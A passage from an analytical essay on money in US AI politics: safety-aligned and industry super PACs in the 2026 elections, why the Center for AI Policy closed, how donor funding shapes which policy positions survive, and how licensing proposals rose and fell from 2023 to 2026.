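In June 2026, Shaunna Thomas launched Guardrails Alliance to counter groups like Leading the Future. By mid-October, its super PAC and 501(c)(4) had together raised $11.7 million. Technology workers provided much of its support, and *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) also lists two unions among its backers, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors.

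Public First mostly spends in favour of candidates, while Guardrails Alliance concentrates on defeating candidates it sees as allies of the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance wants politicians to see AI money as a liability, so Gage classes it as populist. She says safety donors worry most about what advanced AI might do, while populists worry about who controls it. Curi counts Guardrails Alliance as a safety group, and this disagreement partly explains why estimates of safety spending differ.

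Some Democrats warn that its attacks on members of their party could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI. One of its targets was Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Leading the Future had endorsed but not spent money on.

### New York's 12th district

Bores was a member of the New York State Assembly and a former employee of the data company Palantir. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner would very likely go to Congress (WUWM, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

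Leading the Future made Bores its first target. Its opening advertisement said that he would let "dysfunctional bureaucrats" crush innovation, and that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried supported him. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found the claim about Bankman-Fried's groups inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had given to effective altruist groups before his arrest. By primary day, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores.

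Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen added nearly $2 million through his own super PAC, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Another super PAC, Dream NYC, drew on staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. A watchdog group said that Dream NYC's close ties to the Bores campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination, but it did not find that any had occurred.

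Published totals for spending on the race range from $15 million, a figure from the day before the vote, to more than $29 million. Sledge gives $21.3 million for the two main networks, based on FEC records. The highest total, from WYSU (2026), covers all AI and technology groups and so includes donors such as Larsen.

On 23 June Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had beaten Bores, who wrote a law it opposed, but Lasher may vote much as Bores would have.

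The effect of the money is unclear. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. If so, the attacks may have helped him by making him better known, though Encode supports AI regulation and has a motive to say so. Lasher had been the favourite from the start, so Bores might well have lost without any outside spending. Support from Public First also let Bores's opponents attack him as beholden to billionaires.

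Leading the Future could still gain from his defeat if other legislators concluded that writing an AI law was dangerous. Fairshake had taught the same lesson, and it was the best reason for Public First to spend so much on one seat. But the race also hurt Leading the Future, because it led to the staff protest at OpenAI and the loss of Brockman's second gift. In October the investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

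### Leicht's case against concentrated spending

In *The Flood*, Leicht treats the Bores race as a warning to safety donors. He writes about AI policy and wants safety rules passed, but he argues that a few large organisations spending on a few famous races will mostly provoke opposition.

His argument starts from how few safety groups there are. If nearly all the money comes through one network with one style and one set of donors, opponents can easily describe it, raise money against it and run advertisements about it. The two networks then compete in the same districts, because each one's victory would be a public defeat for the other. The attacker doesn't need to match the defender's budget. In New York, Leading the Future spent a little over half as much as Public First, and its target lost. Other politicians see that any position on AI can draw millions of dollars in spending against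 them, and they stop talking about it.

Leicht would rather have many safety organisations with different politics, so that a conservative who cares about national security and a left-wing populist who distrusts AI companies could each find donors they were comfortable with. He thinks money is most useful for persuading politicians to care about AI safety and helping them find a way to talk about it. He expects much lower returns from trying to win a hard-fought election.

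He acknowledges the serious case for concentrating money in one fund. A single large fund can respond quickly when a candidate comes under attack. Ten small groups might have left Bores undefended, which operatives told donors would have given Leading the Future a reputation like Fairshake's.

The evidence supports the first part of Leicht's argument better than the second. Leading the Future's spending drew new opponents, since Cohen, Eliosoff and the founders of Guardrails Alliance all said they were responding to it. But that backlash was against industry money, and one against safety money might be weaker while the public favours regulation. The claim that an attacker can win cheaply also depends on Bores having had a good chance to begin with. Guardrails Alliance was the kind of separate group, with different donors and politics, that Leicht recommends, yet it increased the conflict.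 He accepts that more groups would mean more fights within the movement and thinks the competition would be healthy.

### The November results

Both networks spent mostly in the primaries, $50.7 million by Sledge's count. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and ten won. Its Democrats did well. Two of them, Wiener in San Francisco and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, had written major state AI laws and were going to Congress. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina kept her seat after Public First spent more than $1.6 million in her March primary. Most of its Republicans lost, including Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida, but Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

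Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 (85%) had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races undecided. Public First's rate was 59%, but the comparison means little because Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. It lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, by Gage's count. The worst loss was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Republican Darline Graham lost a Senate seat there to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

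Some of the winning candidates that Leading the Future backed may not help it much. It spent more than $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. But the group doesn't need a majority, because blocking a law is much easier than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate.

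Guardrails Alliance targeted five candidates in the general election, and all five lost. Gage adds the six targets of Tomorrow Together, another populist group, and reports a record of eleven out of eleven. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both lists, so the two groups opposed ten different candidates.

### Why the totals differ

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $48 million | Safety groups and individual donors, to mid-October | Curi |
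| $44.4 million | Safety and populist super PACs, to 6 November | Transformer's tracker, in Gage |
| $27.9 million | Pro-industry super PACs, to 6 November | Transformer's tracker, in Gage |
| Over $63 million | Public First alone, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future alone | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | AI super PACs on all sides, in 68 races | Molly White's tracker, in Stan |

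Curi's figure is higher than the tracker's even though it is three weeks older. Curi's figure includes donations to candidates from individuals such as AI researchers, while the tracker covers only super PACs' independent spending for or against federal candidates. Both include Guardrails Alliance, so neither is a total for donors who care mainly about catastrophic risk.

The networks' own totals are even larger. Public First alone claims to have spent more than the tracker shows for all safety and populist super PACs combined. Its count probably includes issue advertising, staff costs or other spending that a super PAC doesn't report as support for a federal candidate. Leading the Future's total similarly includes the money for Donalds, which went to a state race. Figures can differ even for a single contest. Estimates of the network's spending on Graham range from $3.2 million in the FEC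 records that Gage used to $4.8 million in press reports, perhaps because much of the money came in the last weeks through a newly created super PAC.

The tracker is the best basis for comparing the two sides, because it applies one rule to both. By that measure, safety and populist super PACs spent

$$\frac{\$44.4 \text{ million}}{\$27.9 \text{ million}} \approx 1.6$$

times as much as the pro-industry ones. In lobbying, four AI and technology companies had outspent the safety groups by something like eight to one. Safety donors were therefore much stronger in federal elections than in lobbying, at least in 2026. The comparison leaves out technology money that went elsewhere. Meta set aside $65 million for state races, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), and Fairshake spent $166 million.

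These totals exclude the post-election reports, which committees had to file with the FEC by 3 December. Those reports are unlikely to change the spending figures much, because super PACs report late advertisements within a day or so. They are more useful for identifying people who gave in the final weeks.

### What the Democratic wave hides

Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans in November, and this alone could explain most of the results. Gage names 24 general-election candidates whom various AI groups supported or attacked. A guess that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right about 22 of them. The exceptions are Ricketts, a Republican who won, and Gomez, a Democrat who lost.

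The perfect record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together is therefore weak evidence, since nine of their ten opponents were Republicans running in a very bad year for their party. Gomez's defeat is more informative because a Democratic wave can't have caused it, but one incumbent can lose for many local reasons.

Public First's results are also hard to attribute to its spending. The Republicans it backed may have lost because of their party, and the Democrats it backed might have won without its help. In Florida it supported Singer against the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had backed in the primary. Moskowitz won, but that may be because of his party rather than the industry's support.

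Primaries are a better test because both candidates come from the same party. Foushee's primary is the most plausible case of Public First money deciding a seat, if her margin was as narrow as NDTV Profit says. But she was the incumbent, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she "sailed" to victory. Super PACs also prefer candidates who look likely to win, so their success rate would be high even if their advertisements had no effect. A convincing estimate of that effect would need a comparison with similar races in which the groups chose not to spend.

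Concern about AI may have added to the wave. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in the September poll, a difference that may arise partly because people asked directly about one subject tend to say that it matters. On election day, voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* warns against reading too much into these results, since about half of the measures were in Ohio and some only changed zoning or approval rules. Most of the opposition was about electricity, land and jobs, so winning by attacking a data centre does not commit a new member to voting for safety tests on advanced models.

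## How funding keeps some positions alive and ends others

A donor can build a super PAC in a few months and let it lapse after the election. Groups that want to influence legislation have to last much longer, because Congress may ignore a subject for years and then take it up suddenly. The positions lawmakers hear therefore depend partly on which groups donors keep funding.

A lobbying group needs a lasting presence in Washington. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small 501(c)(4) that closed in 2025, tried to meet with most of the House and Senate aides who handle AI about once a quarter for half an hour each, or about two hours a year per aide. At that rate, it takes years to become someone an aide would call for advice. If the group closes, much of that work is lost, although its lobbyists may take some contacts to their next jobs.

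An advocacy group also needs a recognisable stance. According to Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), congressional offices often asked him what some other group thought of his proposals. The answer helps an office only if the other group will still hold that view when a bill comes up. Donors want to know what they are paying for, and CAIP's staff took salaries well below the market rate because they believed in its mission. A sudden change of position could put off both, as well as allies who had relied on the old one. CAIP also left some popular causes, such as funding for voluntary AI standards, mostly to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which were already known for them.

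A group's need for funding can conflict with its commitment to a policy position. It can stay in Washington for decades by changing what it asks for, or it can keep asking for the same thing until nobody will fund the group.

### Selection, adjustment and closure

Donors can affect which positions lawmakers hear without telling anyone what to say. The simplest way is to fund groups that already agree with them. A group may also change its message, or keep quiet about something, to win or keep a grant. A group that can't find a willing donor may close and drop out of the debate.

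Funding can change what Congress hears even when everyone is free to say what they believe, because donors select which advocates to support and groups that lose their funding close. These effects can be as large as that of advocates adjusting their positions to suit donors, which is what critics mean when they say donors buy opinions.

Suppose ten groups put catastrophic risk first and ten put other AI issues first. Donors prefer groups that put catastrophic risk first, so 90% of those survive each year, compared with 60% of the others. No new groups start, and nobody changes their mind. After three years, the numbers left are

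$$10 \times 0.9^3 \approx 7.3 \quad \text{and} \quad 10 \times 0.6^3 \approx 2.2.$$

The groups that put catastrophic risk first began as 50% of the field and now make up

$$\frac{7.3}{7.3 + 2.2} \approx 77\%.$$

An aide who started in the third year would hear mostly about catastrophic risk and might reasonably take this for expert consensus.

Adjustment could also produce a share of about 77%, if all twenty groups survived and five or six of them switched to putting catastrophic risk first. The share of groups that hold a position is therefore not enough to determine how money affected that position. Telling the mechanisms apart requires the history of each group, including those that no longer exist.

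| Mechanism | Evidence from a single group | Evidence from the whole field |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | It held the same position before its first grant | Groups that already agree with donors get most of the new money |
| Adjustment | Its position moves after a grant, before a renewal or when its funder's views change | Few groups close, but their positions converge |
| Closure | Its position stays the same until it shuts down | Groups disappear, and those that disappear tend to share a position |

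Evidence of how funding affects which positions survive is hard to collect, because grant applications are usually private and groups that have shut down are easy to forget. Nobody seems to have compiled it for AI policy. Even a complete record could mislead, since groups also change their positions to please lawmakers, and some close because they did poor work.

### Research on patronage

In 1965 Mancur Olson pointed out that most people have little reason to pay dues to an interest group if they will benefit from its work anyway. If a group wins cleaner air, everyone breathes it, including people who never paid. Political scientists had previously assumed that interest groups formed more or less naturally. David Truman, for example, argued in 1951 that people who share a grievance come to recognise it and then organise. Preventing an AI catastrophe is an extreme case of Olson's problem,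 because everyone on Earth would benefit.

Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, studied how interest groups form and survive. In 1980 and 1981 he sent questionnaires to 913 associations that had open membership and an interest in national policy, and received 564 usable replies. Almost 80% of these groups were built around a profession or industry. The rest were citizen groups, which anyone could join and which mostly existed to promote a cause. Earlier studies had concentrated on how leaders attract members. Walker concluded that a group's origins and survival depend even more on whether its leaders can raise money from outside the membership.

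Walker's survey supports the idea that donors help decide which causes have organised advocates, but it could only cover groups that existed in 1980, so it missed those that had failed to find a patron. It also left out university research centres and many other nonprofits without members, which would exclude most of the organisations that AI safety donors support. These organisations probably depend on patrons even more than the groups Walker surveyed, since many collect no dues.

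Walker also compared groups' policy goals with those of their patrons. A survey taken at one time can show that the two agree, but not whether the patron chose a like-minded group or the group adopted the patron's view.

In 1986 the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert combined newspaper reports of protests with data on grants from foundations and other elite donors to find out whether outside money had started the civil rights movement and whether it later tamed it. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides on this research, shows that Black protest peaked before the funding did, so the money was a response to the movement and can't have started it. Jenkins and Eckert called their article *Channeling Black Insurgency* because they thought patrons had steered the movement towards professional organisations.

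The slides also cover data on the income of seven civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, which suggest that militancy by radical groups increased donations to moderate ones. If so, a radical position can help fund its more moderate rivals even if it attracts little money itself. Something similar may have happened in AI policy, where a demand for a worldwide halt makes mandatory audits look modest. This is plausible, but there are no comparable funding data to test it.

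Civil rights groups had churches, local chapters and large numbers of volunteers before foundations began funding them. In AI safety, by contrast, the money came first, and the movement still has few volunteers. An AI group that loses its main donor usually has no other support, so closures probably affect AI policy more than they affected civil rights.

Of the studies discussed here, Bertrand and colleagues' study of corporate gifts comes closest to separating selection from adjustment, because it looks at what nonprofits do after a gift. It covers federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016. Officials often treat agreement between a company and a nonprofit as a sign that an argument has merit, and they may not know that the company has been funding the nonprofit. Besides the effects on nonprofits' comments, the researchers found a link between gifts and the rules themselves. When a company's recent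 grantees had also commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final version was closer to the company's own comments.

In an earlier version of the paper, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018) concluded that companies use grants strategically to induce favourable comments. That is a reasonable reading, but it doesn't prove that any nonprofit changed its mind. A charity may have already agreed with the company but lacked the money to write a detailed comment. An official who treats the company's and the charity's comments as independent is equally misled in both cases.

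Most corporate charity doesn't seem to work like this. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand and three of the same colleagues estimated that 6.3% of it may be politically motivated, which was 2.5 times what companies gave each year through their political action committees. The estimate can't be applied to AI safety donors, who usually say openly that they give to reduce risks from AI. For these donors, it is more useful to ask what happens to the groups they decide not to fund.

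### What the Center for AI Policy wanted

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. It tried to persuade Congress to pass binding safety rules for the developers of the most advanced AI models. Few other groups were openly asking for such rules at the federal level. In April 2024 it published a full draft bill, the Responsible AI Act. Senators had released short frameworks by then, but according to Green-Lowe, no other group had written a comprehensive bill.

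The bill would have set up a licensing system. In April 2025 CAIP rewrote it for a Republican Congress, shifting work from officials to private auditors. Developers of the most advanced models would have to pay for independent safety audits. A small government office, with special powers to recruit technical experts, would check the audits and could block a model's release if it wasn't satisfied.

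Under the bill, large data centres would also have to meet security standards and know who their customers were, and wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have to report the sales. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, its developer could not escape liability by blaming a smaller business partner. People who together suffered at least $1 billion in damage could sue as a group. The government would have emergency powers to act against a system that was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control.

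CAIP did not ask for a pause in AI development. Green-Lowe thought a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence research would probably do more to reduce existential risk, if countries could agree on one and enforce it. But when his staff raised a ban or pause with congressional aides, they got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". When they raised audits instead, aides invited them back. He also argued that the bill would make a later pause easier, because the government would already know where the chips were and would have hired people who understood them.

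This is one of the best-documented cases of an AI safety group asking for less than it wanted. CAIP did so to keep Congress's attention, and there is no sign that a donor had requested it. The 2025 rewrite had a similar cause. A group that moderates its demands may just be listening to the people it lobbies, and researchers need to rule that out before they attribute the change to donors.

CAIP reported 406 meetings with congressional staff in under two years. It endorsed about a dozen bills, and was the only listed endorser of one that would have funded screening of synthetic DNA orders. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe did not name the offices, citing Washington etiquette, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered. The number of meetings is also an imperfect measure of success because, as he accepts,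 even unwelcome groups can usually get one or two.

### How the money ran out

CAIP raised money easily in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after half an hour on Zoom. Green-Lowe estimated that it took about 80 hours to find and recruit an employee and one hour to raise that person's annual salary. He expanded the staff to ten, which he considered cautious at the time.

Then CAIP's funding fell by more than half. In May 2025 Green-Lowe published an appeal on forums popular with effective altruists. CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year, or about $133,000 a month, and had about $150,000 left. That was enough for it to operate until the end of the month and then close in an orderly way.

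Eight funders had turned CAIP down, including Open Philanthropy, the blogger Scott Alexander, and even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wanted stricter rules than CAIP did. Five other possible sources remained, but their timing was bad. The Future of Life Institute would not announce its grants until June, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported CAIP before, would probably not pay until September or October. Another donor had promised money for a sister charity that was still waiting for IRS approval.

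The appeal brought in some small gifts, including one of $10,000 from a reader. One commenter liked CAIP's proposals but did not want to give alone, since a donation would be worth much less if the group closed anyway. He suggested a pact in which nobody paid until pledges reached a certain total. This was Olson's collective action problem again, among people who already agreed about the danger. CAIP closed later that year.

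Green-Lowe had expected this to matter most in a crisis. Congress rarely passes ambitious laws without a shock, he argued, and after one it turns to people it already knows and plans that already exist. He thought advocates had wasted such a chance in spring 2023, when lawmakers were alarmed about AI and the movement had no bill to offer. The next shock was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, 14 months after CAIP's money ran out. At its minimum budget, staying open until then would have cost

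$$14 \times \$133{,}000 \approx \$1.9 \text{ million},$$

about an eighth of what Public First spent on Alex Bores's primary campaign.

It is unclear how much difference CAIP would have made. Lawmakers found other people to ask, including MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and the head of the testing group METR. CAIP's main proposal, government approval before release, also still had supporters, since the signatories of the Humans First letter had asked for it two months before the attack. But most of CAIP's relationships with congressional aides ended with the group, as did the team that had drafted the bill.

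### Why donors said no

According to Green-Lowe, none of the eight funders gave him a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some said they had better opportunities. Others no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, or had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding. This is his account of private conversations, and at least one funder remembered things differently. A staff member at Manifund, a website that raises money for projects like CAIP, replied that Manifund hadn't spoken with CAIP before, and offered to pass on the money if the appeal on its site raised at least $50,000.

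The funders have said very little in public. One reader of the appeal thought this was a warning to small donors. Large funders usually know more about a group than outsiders do, and they gain nothing by publishing criticism of it. If all of them have declined to fund it, they may well have a good reason that they don't want to put in writing.

A simple calculation helps to show what eight refusals mean. Suppose each funder had a 30% chance of supporting a sound lobbying group, and that they made up their minds independently. The chance that all eight would refuse is

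$$0.7^8 \approx 6\%.$$

Either the funders thought CAIP was considerably weaker than a sound group, or they did not decide independently. Both are likely. Some of the funders relied on other people's opinions of CAIP, and in a field this small they may have asked the same people. Sharing opinions helps donors avoid many bad grants, but it also means that a group with eight possible funders may face only one or two independent decisions, so one mistaken judgement can close it.

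A former staff member later wrote that CAIP's own mistakes probably mattered more than they had first believed, after hearing this from several people who knew the funders. CAIP had hired too quickly, had some employees in roles that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. People disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. One person who left doubted that Congress would pass significant legislation in the next few years and was not excited about the team. Meanwhile, other lobbying groups had started with no visible trouble raising money, which suggests that the problem was partly specific to CAIP.

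Green-Lowe gave more weight to funders' preference for research. He estimated that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. The former staff member roughly calculated that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the $800 million spent annually on AI safety, or 2.5%, with a plausible range from 1% to 15%. Large funders also employed about four times as many academic researchers as people with advocacy experience, so they may have been better at recognising good research than good lobbying. A research grant produces a paper within months, but even good lobbying can take years to show results.

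But funders had respectable reasons for this preference. A weak research paper mostly wastes money, while a clumsy lobbyist can tie an issue to one party, help pass a bad law that Congress never repeals, or leave a poor first impression of the whole subject. Many funders seem to have accepted lobbying in principle but wanted very experienced people to do it. Open Philanthropy, for instance, gave large grants to ARI, whose president and in-house lobbyists had worked in Congress. By 2025 CAIP also had three people with long Washington policy experience, but donors may have been slow to notice.

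Legal form was another obstacle. Private foundations and donor-advised funds have difficulty giving to a 501(c)(4), and a charity that passes too much money to one can endanger its own status. Manifund, for example, had a limited budget for such gifts and wasn't sure it could cover the full $400,000 CAIP was seeking through it. These rules apply to every lobbying group, whatever it wants from Congress, so they tend to favour research over lobbying even if donors have no preference.

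Some readers suspected a financial motive. One commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal argued that most big funders either had investments in AI companies or were close to people who did, and so didn't want to slow AI down. Dustin Moskovitz was indeed an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. But the commenter wasn't confident that these ties explained CAIP's trouble, and praised Jaan Tallinn, who funded CAIP despite having invested early in Anthropic.

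The financial explanation also fits this bill poorly. CAIP estimated that complying with strict rules of the kind it wanted would cost the whole industry about $1 billion a year. Even several times that amount would hardly threaten the value of a stake in Anthropic, though a blocked release could hurt any one company badly. Funders would have a stronger financial motive to oppose groups that want to stop development altogether. Another reader offered a subtler version, in which funders sincerely believe that AI companies can behave responsibly and choose grantees who agree, which would be ordinary selection without any dishonesty.

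Open Philanthropy's known policy views don't suggest that it objected to CAIP's main idea. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI policy grants, wrote that there was no consensus on how best to respond to AI, or even on whether faster progress was good or bad. By 2023 he had published a list of policies he tentatively favoured, including a licence for developing the most advanced models. His tentative support doesn't mean Open Philanthropy was willing to fund lobbying for the idea, but it makes it less likely that the two organisations simply disagreed about the policy.

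The political climate may explain CAIP's trouble raising money as much as any of these other factors. One commenter who had worked in government relations pointed out that Politico's coverage had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors. CAIP also appealed for money three months before the launch of Leading the Future, which prompted many AI safety donors to spend on politics. CAIP would probably have found it easier to raise money a year later.

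CAIP's closure is therefore weak evidence that donors were punishing its position. Doubts about the team, shared among a few well-connected funders who already set a high standard for lobbying, could explain it even if none of them objected to mandatory audits. Either way, Congress no longer heard from one of the few groups openly asking for such rules. A better test would compare several groups of similar quality that wanted different policies, but there were too few in 2025.

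### Reports of self-censorship

Adjustment is the hardest mechanism to observe, since a group that drops an idea to please a donor has good reason not to mention it. Most of the evidence comes from people who would criticise funders only anonymously, such as the researchers in Politico's October 2023 article who feared losing grants. That December, Politico quoted an unnamed biosecurity researcher in Washington who called funders linked to effective altruism "an epic infiltration" of policy circles. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* repeated the remark.

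These reports show that some researchers were afraid, or at least hostile, but not that anyone lost a grant for speaking out. In the VentureBeat quotation, the speaker doesn't explain why they wanted to remain anonymous, and people in Washington also ask for anonymity because their employer forbids interviews or because they want to avoid a quarrel. Critics who keep quiet about a funder also haven't necessarily changed their positions to suit it. A biosecurity researcher has done so if they privately think extinction is a distraction but write papers about it. Someone who writes honest papers and only keeps quiet about the funder has not.

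An anonymous survey could help show whether grantees adjust their policy positions to suit their funders. If grantees' anonymous answers differed noticeably from those they give under their own names, and the answers of researchers with other funders did not, that would be good evidence of adjustment. Without such a survey, critics can cite the lack of complaints from grantees as proof of fear, while funders can cite it as proof that nothing is wrong.

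In 2023, Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, said that many effective altruist institutions did not want to fund public campaigns for a pause because they could lose their influence with AI companies. Her claim is about which groups get funded, since the groups in question had not changed their position. Elmore was herself trying to build the kind of campaign that these institutions were declining to support.

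Her explanation is plausible. Some funders thought they could make AI safer by staying on good terms with the companies, and PauseAI US has had to keep looking for donors. But a funder could also have decided that a pause had no chance in Congress, as CAIP did after raising the idea with aides, or that street protests would make the subject look unserious. SFF has funded PauseAI's work, so not every funder was reluctant. Only internal documents from the funders, or a candid former employee, could establish that concern about access to companies was the deciding reason.

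A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal described another kind of silence. This reader wrote that people who lobby for AI safety tend not to say what they really mean so that they can get into important meetings, and that nobody listens to them at the crucial moment because they got there by being quiet. Lawmakers cause this silence more than donors do, but a donor can make it worse by judging success by the number of meetings.

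### Grantees who disagree with their funders

Several organisations have openly disagreed with their funders and kept their funding, which suggests that grantees do not routinely adjust their positions to suit funders. RAND published its finding that a chatbot gave no significant help in planning a biological attack, and Open Philanthropy made further grants to it afterwards. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET wrote about the benefits of open-weight models. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, criticised AI safety super PACs for hiding their donors. FLI moved towards political campaigning against the wishes of Vitalik Buterin, its largest donor.

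Most of these organisations did not depend heavily on their next grant. RAND gets most of its income from government, CSET had several years of funding in hand, and Buterin had already made his gift. This suggests that the size and length of a grant matter more for independence than any promise in the grant agreement. A group with five years' money can risk offending its funder much more easily than one with a month's money left. Green-Lowe criticised funders publicly when CAIP was nearly out of money, but those funders had already refused him.

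The list of dissenters has the same gap as Walker's survey, because it would miss any organisation that disagreed with its funder and then quietly closed. It also includes few disagreements about the central question. RAND's experiment cast doubt on one piece of evidence and Transformer complained about transparency, but neither organisation argued that its funder was wrong to worry about catastrophic risk. A few Horizon fellows have come close in essays against apocalyptic arguments, and Horizon's donors have kept funding the programme.

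New donations from Anthropic's staff may improve the chances of groups like CAIP. A group that one funder rejects could find another among hundreds of newly rich engineers, and would have less reason to adjust its views to suit Coefficient. That depends on the new donors deciding independently. If they all ask the same few advisers which groups are good, there will be many more donors but few additional independent decisions. The donors also share an employer whose products these groups want to regulate, so they may be much more willing to fund a campaign for audits than one for a halt.

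## Which positions changed and which held, 2023 to 2026

The record since 2023 only partly supports the expectation that funded groups will keep asking for the same thing because donors and congressional offices like them to have a recognisable stance. Most AI safety groups stopped asking for licensing within about two years. Opposition to federal preemption lasted much longer, and a few groups kept calling for a halt to AI development even when hardly anyone in Congress would discuss it.

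| Position | Who moved | Who held | Best explanation for the moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and other strict limits | Encode and its allies, 2024–2025; OpenAI, by 2025 | Center for AI Policy, until it closed | Political feasibility |
| No federal preemption | Encode and Public Knowledge, July 2026 | Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | The sponsors rewrote the bill |
| Slowing or halting development | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 2024; Anthropic's chief executive, 2026 | Future of Life Institute (FLI), PauseAI | New evidence, as each of them read it |

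### Licensing and SB 1047

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI systems and withdraw licences from companies that broke safety rules. Many AI safety advocates agreed. Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott of RAND were promoting the idea in Congress, and the Center for AI Policy put it in a draft bill in 2024.

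Licensing shifts the burden of proof to companies, which have to satisfy the government before they act. That appealed to people who feared that the first serious accident might be irreversible. But a licensing agency has to tell safe models from dangerous ones, and in 2023 nobody had a reliable test. Critics also suspected OpenAI's motives, since a company with a large legal department can get through a licensing process much more easily than a start-up can. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs that used more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations and about the results of their safety tests, but it did not require licences.

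California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that passed the same computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. It didn't require a licence either, but developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The original bill would also have created a state regulator for these models and let the attorney general sue a careless developer before anyone was hurt.

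In August Wiener dropped the new regulator and sharply limited those lawsuits, partly at Anthropic's suggestion. Anthropic had argued that the state should punish companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, rather than prescribe safety measures while the science was changing so fast. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, writing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

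Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended transparency, incident reporting and outside checks. SB 53, the milder law that Wiener passed in 2025 with Encode's help, mostly follows the first two recommendations. It doesn't require developers to hire an auditor or show that they can shut a model down.

The veto best explains this retreat. AI had not become less capable in the meantime, so new evidence can't be why advocates settled for less. There is also no sign that Encode's donors wanted a weaker bill, although private pressure from a donor would rarely leave a record. Opponents' money probably mattered more, since technology companies and investors had lobbied hard against SB 1047.

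OpenAI, which no AI safety donor was paying to lobby, retreated even further. In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. He had a commercial reason to say so, as he had for his earlier position. But the company and its critics both gave up on the same idea within two years, and a change in what politicians will accept is a more natural explanation for that than a change in any one group's funding.

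Licensing came back in 2026, this time through executive action. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to break into computer systems. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) reports that senior officials in the Trump administration, which had spent months dismissing such risks, then began to consider making developers get approval before release, much as drug companies do. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI safety, calls this a licensing regime in all but name. He thinks it was a bad one, because officials improvised it under laws written for other purposes and gave Anthropic no formal chance to object.

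Few of the groups that dropped licensing in 2024 had asked for it again by the time the idea returned. It returned because a particular model alarmed officials, roughly as Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy had predicted.

### Opposition to preemption

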